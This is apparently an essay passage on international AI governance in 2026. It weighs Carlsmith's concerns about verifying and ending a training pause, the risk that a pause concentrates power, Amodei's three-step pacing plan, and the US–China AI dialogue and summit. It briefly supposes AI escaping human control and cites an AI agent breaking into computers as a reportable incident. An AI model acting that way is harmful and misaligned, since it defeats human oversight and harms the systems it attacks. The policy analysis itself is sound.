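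The members would also need someone to judge whether the conditions had been met. Within one country, a company can show its methods to a regulator that does not compete with it. An international body would probably employ people from rival countries, and Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed such a body would soon reach China. Any secret Chinese projects could then use that information. A pause may therefore be easier to start than to end, because inspectors can count chips without learning how a model works, but they cannot judge whether the model is safe without learning this.

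### Who ends up with the power

The simplest solution to the problem of secrets is to merge the rival projects into one, so that there are no secrets between them. Another is for a single country to become strong enough to enforce the rules on everyone else without showing them anything. Either would put the most powerful technology in the world under one authority, which is Carlsmith's most important concern about international restraint.

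The danger that a pause will concentrate power depends on the kind of pause. A company that stops its own training gains no power over anyone. A national regulator can also stop a project without controlling any AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. The danger increases when the body that orders the pause also runs the only project allowed to continue, or has the only army that can enforce the order.

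Carlsmith answers his own concern in several ways. Like Scher and colleagues, he points out that unrestrained development could also concentrate power, and that a pause would give countries time to prepare. Governments that do not believe AI could escape human control might still support a pause to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. The members could also divide oversight among several independent bodies, make them publish what they do, and have their powers expire unless renewed.

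These replies are more convincing for a halt than for a joint project. Expiring powers can prevent a group of inspectors from becoming permanent, but an organisation that controlled the only superintelligence might be able to ignore an expiry date. The safeguards also make the pause harder to manage. If five independent bodies must each approve a new training run, any one of them can prolong the pause, and if their powers expire every few years, developers can wait for a renewal to fail.

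Restraint can also shift power between countries. Carlsmith thinks that some people concerned about AI safety have been too slow to admit that it could make democracies lose their lead over authoritarian states. By contrast, Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's call for a slower pace as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The effect depends on how the limit is designed. Freezing every country at its current level would preserve the American lead, while allowing every country to train up to the same limit would let China catch up.

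In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection to letting the companies set the pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is currently in the lead and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down by the same amount, Anthropic would stay ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to set the pace, though it does not show that slowing down is a bad idea.

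### What the steps of 2026 commit anyone to

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They said the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of AI development, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools (Fortune, 2026). They added that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The letter does not call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

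The signatories were therefore asking for the first step of the second sequence. The letter binds no one, including the companies they work for, but it is still useful evidence because people who build these systems said that the means to slow AI development did not yet exist.

The US government has some control over releases. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Both interventions affected who could use a finished model, but neither stopped anyone from training the next one.

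In September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow how quickly they improve their models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the same access that employees have. Then, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, with help from governments where necessary. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, which Amodei expects to be much harder.

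Anthropic committed itself to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies agreed to be watched, but not to slow down by any particular amount. The evaluators could report that a company was ignoring its own safety rules, and their experience would help future inspectors, but Amodei's plan did not let them stop a training run. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, then said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would give defenders more time but would not delay the development of a dangerous model.

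Amodei's second and third steps need governments, and the first responses were discouraging. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes that either is playing the prisoner's dilemma or thinks the risk is small. Inspectors alone would not persuade him to hold back in either case.

Without a law, the companies' promises about evaluators are voluntary, so a company that shut its evaluators out would face embarrassment but probably no legal penalty.

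### The US–China dialogue

The agreement that the United States and China announced in late September 2026 is also a very early step. According to both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", but this is Trump's preferred name for AI in general and does not mean that the talks are about AI that far exceeds human abilities. Neither government promised to limit training or to let the other inspect anything.

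Even the incident channel requires preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country tells the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the reports. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might qualify. Without a reporting law, a government might learn of such an attack from the victims.

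The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing these methods could help correct false beliefs about the danger if each government trusted the other's results.

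The leaders met on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the summit to oppose global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the more general Chinese account, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a separate session.

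An agreement on the use of AI in military decisions could prevent some accidents, but it would not slow the development of a more powerful model. The United States was also still trying to preserve its lead while the two governments discussed how to warn each other about AI. HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* reports that, on the day the leaders met, a new American rule further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

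Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Agreeing on which incidents to report would be much easier than agreeing to limit training, and it would give both governments some practice in admitting a failure to a rival.
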